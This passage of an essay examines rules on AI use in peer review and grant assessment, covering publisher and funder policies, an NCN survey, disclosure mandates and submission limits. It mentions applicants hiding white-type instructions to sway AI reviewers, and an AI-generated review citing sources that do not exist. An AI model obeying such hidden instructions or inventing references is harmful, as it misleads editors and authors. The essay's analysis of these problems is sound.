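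Generated reviews can also shift the work of reading back to the author. In one case that Remisiewicz recounts, a reviewer rejected a paper and recommended further reading, and the author had to look for these sources, which turned out not to exist.

### Confidentiality, bans and locally run models

A reviewer receives an unpublished manuscript in confidence, and the company behind an online chatbot may store whatever the reviewer pastes into it. Most of the rules start from this problem. Remisiewicz compares those of the main publishers and editors' organisations:

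| Organisation | Rule for reviewers |
|---|---|
| Elsevier | No AI for the scientific assessment; neither the manuscript nor the review may go into an outside AI tool, even to correct the language |
| Springer Nature | No uploading of manuscripts; reviewers must disclose any AI help with the assessment |
| Taylor & Francis | No AI-generated reviews, but AI may polish the language of a finished one |
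| AAAS, publisher of *Science* | No AI for generating or writing reviews |
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors | Reviewers must ask the journal before using AI |

Public funders are stricter with reviewers than with applicants. According to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*, the US National Institutes of Health barred reviewers from using language models in June 2023. The US National Science Foundation bars reviewers from using AI tools it has not approved, but only encourages applicants to say whether they used AI.

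Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) took a similar position in May 2025. Applicants may use AI for summaries, diagrams, translation and language correction if they check the output and take responsibility for it. Reviewers may not use it to assess proposals. In October 2025 NCN surveyed recent applicants, and 2,708 of the 8,863 it invited replied. Just over 40% had used generative AI in a proposal, and about 60% thought NCN should allow it. But 67% opposed its use in assessing proposals, as did 72% of those who had won grants. Researchers evidently want to use AI themselves but have people judge their proposals, which is consistent if they consider the proposal their own work and the assessment the reviewer's.

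The survey gives no sign that using AI helps applicants win grants. In OPUS, a competition open to researchers at any stage, winners were 6 percentage points more likely than losers to report using it. In two competitions for early-career researchers, losers were more likely to report using it, by 8 and 5 points. AI use was self-reported, and winners were more likely to answer the survey.

A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer or on a university server would solve the confidentiality problem. Guichard and colleagues suggest this for reviewing, and many of NCN's respondents wanted it for proposals. Remisiewicz describes a procedure in which the reviewer reads the paper and forms an opinion, then asks a local model for strengths, weaknesses and questions to use as a checklist. This seems sensible but saves little reading time, since the reviewer still reads the whole paper. Poorer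 universities may also be unable to afford the hardware. And a local model's reviews can be just as lenient as an online model's, or the model just as easy to fool. NCN's respondents worried about applicants who hide instructions to the AI in white type.

### Disclosure, and whether policies change behaviour

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) compares disclosing AI use to declaring funding or conflicts of interest. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, accept that reporting tools and methods supports honest research, but would let authors decide whether to disclose help with writing. The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) set four levels, from no disclosure to a detailed account of the process, depending on what the AI did.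 This seems the best of the three approaches, because it is far more important to tell readers that a model interpreted the data than that it corrected the punctuation.

Disclosure rules have had little visible effect so far. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, compared more than 5,000 journals. About 70% had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure, but AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in those journals as in the others. That growth alone doesn't show that the rules failed, since they permit AI use. The lack of honesty is more damaging, since only 76 of the roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu examined disclosed AI use. Some of the rest used no AI or didn't need to declare it, but that can hardly explain a rate of one in a thousand.

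Bans may work no better without enforcement. The American Association for Cancer Research banned its reviewers from using language models in late 2023. The amount of text in their reviews that Pangram's detector flagged as AI-generated then fell by half, but it more than doubled in early 2024 and kept rising.

*AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a preprint, argues that authors under-report their use of AI because they are penalised for disclosing it. It proposes that journals forbid reviewers to penalise disclosure, tell them how to interpret it, distinguish between types of use, and give authors a way to complain. By contrast, the NCN respondents who favoured regulated use thought that a declaration should affect the proposal's assessment. They also proposed making it compulsory, with random checks of users' logs and sanctions for false statements. Applicants who expected to lose points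 for declaring AI use would have a good reason not to declare it. A funder could avoid this by showing reviewers only the declarations about the research itself, not those about language help.

### Limits on submissions and automatic checks

The argument about editors' and reviewers' workload best supports rules that make papers harder to submit or easier to screen. arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Enforcing this limit doesn't require detecting AI text or relying on authors to disclose it. It would have stopped most of the 104 papers that appeared under Polson's name in August, regardless of how they were written. But it also restricts honest researchers who produce many papers, and some people may evade it by submitting through co-authors.

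Automatic reference checks move work back to the author. A journal could ask for a DOI with each reference where one exists, have software compare the reference with the DOI record, and return the manuscript if several don't match. This would catch a wholly invented bibliography before anyone spent 20 minutes on the paper, but it would miss a real source that doesn't support the claim. An editor would also have to check old books and archival documents by hand. Requiring authors to deposit data and code helps in a similar way, but only if somebody runs the code.

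### Which rules Jemielniak supports

Jemielniak clearly endorses truthful declarations, since he faults authors who lie about AI or break rules they have agreed to, but this doesn't settle which rules a journal should have. He also endorses using data, code, reviews and replication to judge research, though requiring authors to deposit data would go further. Submission limits and automatic reference checks follow from his argument about the burden on editors and reviewers, but he does not propose them there.

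He uses the same argument to explain why *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* forbid or narrowly limit the use of AI in producing articles. This doesn't mean he supports a ban, and a general one would be hard to reconcile with his view that Tokarczuk may use AI as much as she likes.

Jemielniak's position on confidentiality, locally run models and funders' bans on AI reviewing is unclear. The argument that AI text takes less effort to write than to read doesn't settle it. Taken alone, that argument might even favour AI reviewers, because they would make reading nearly as easy as writing.
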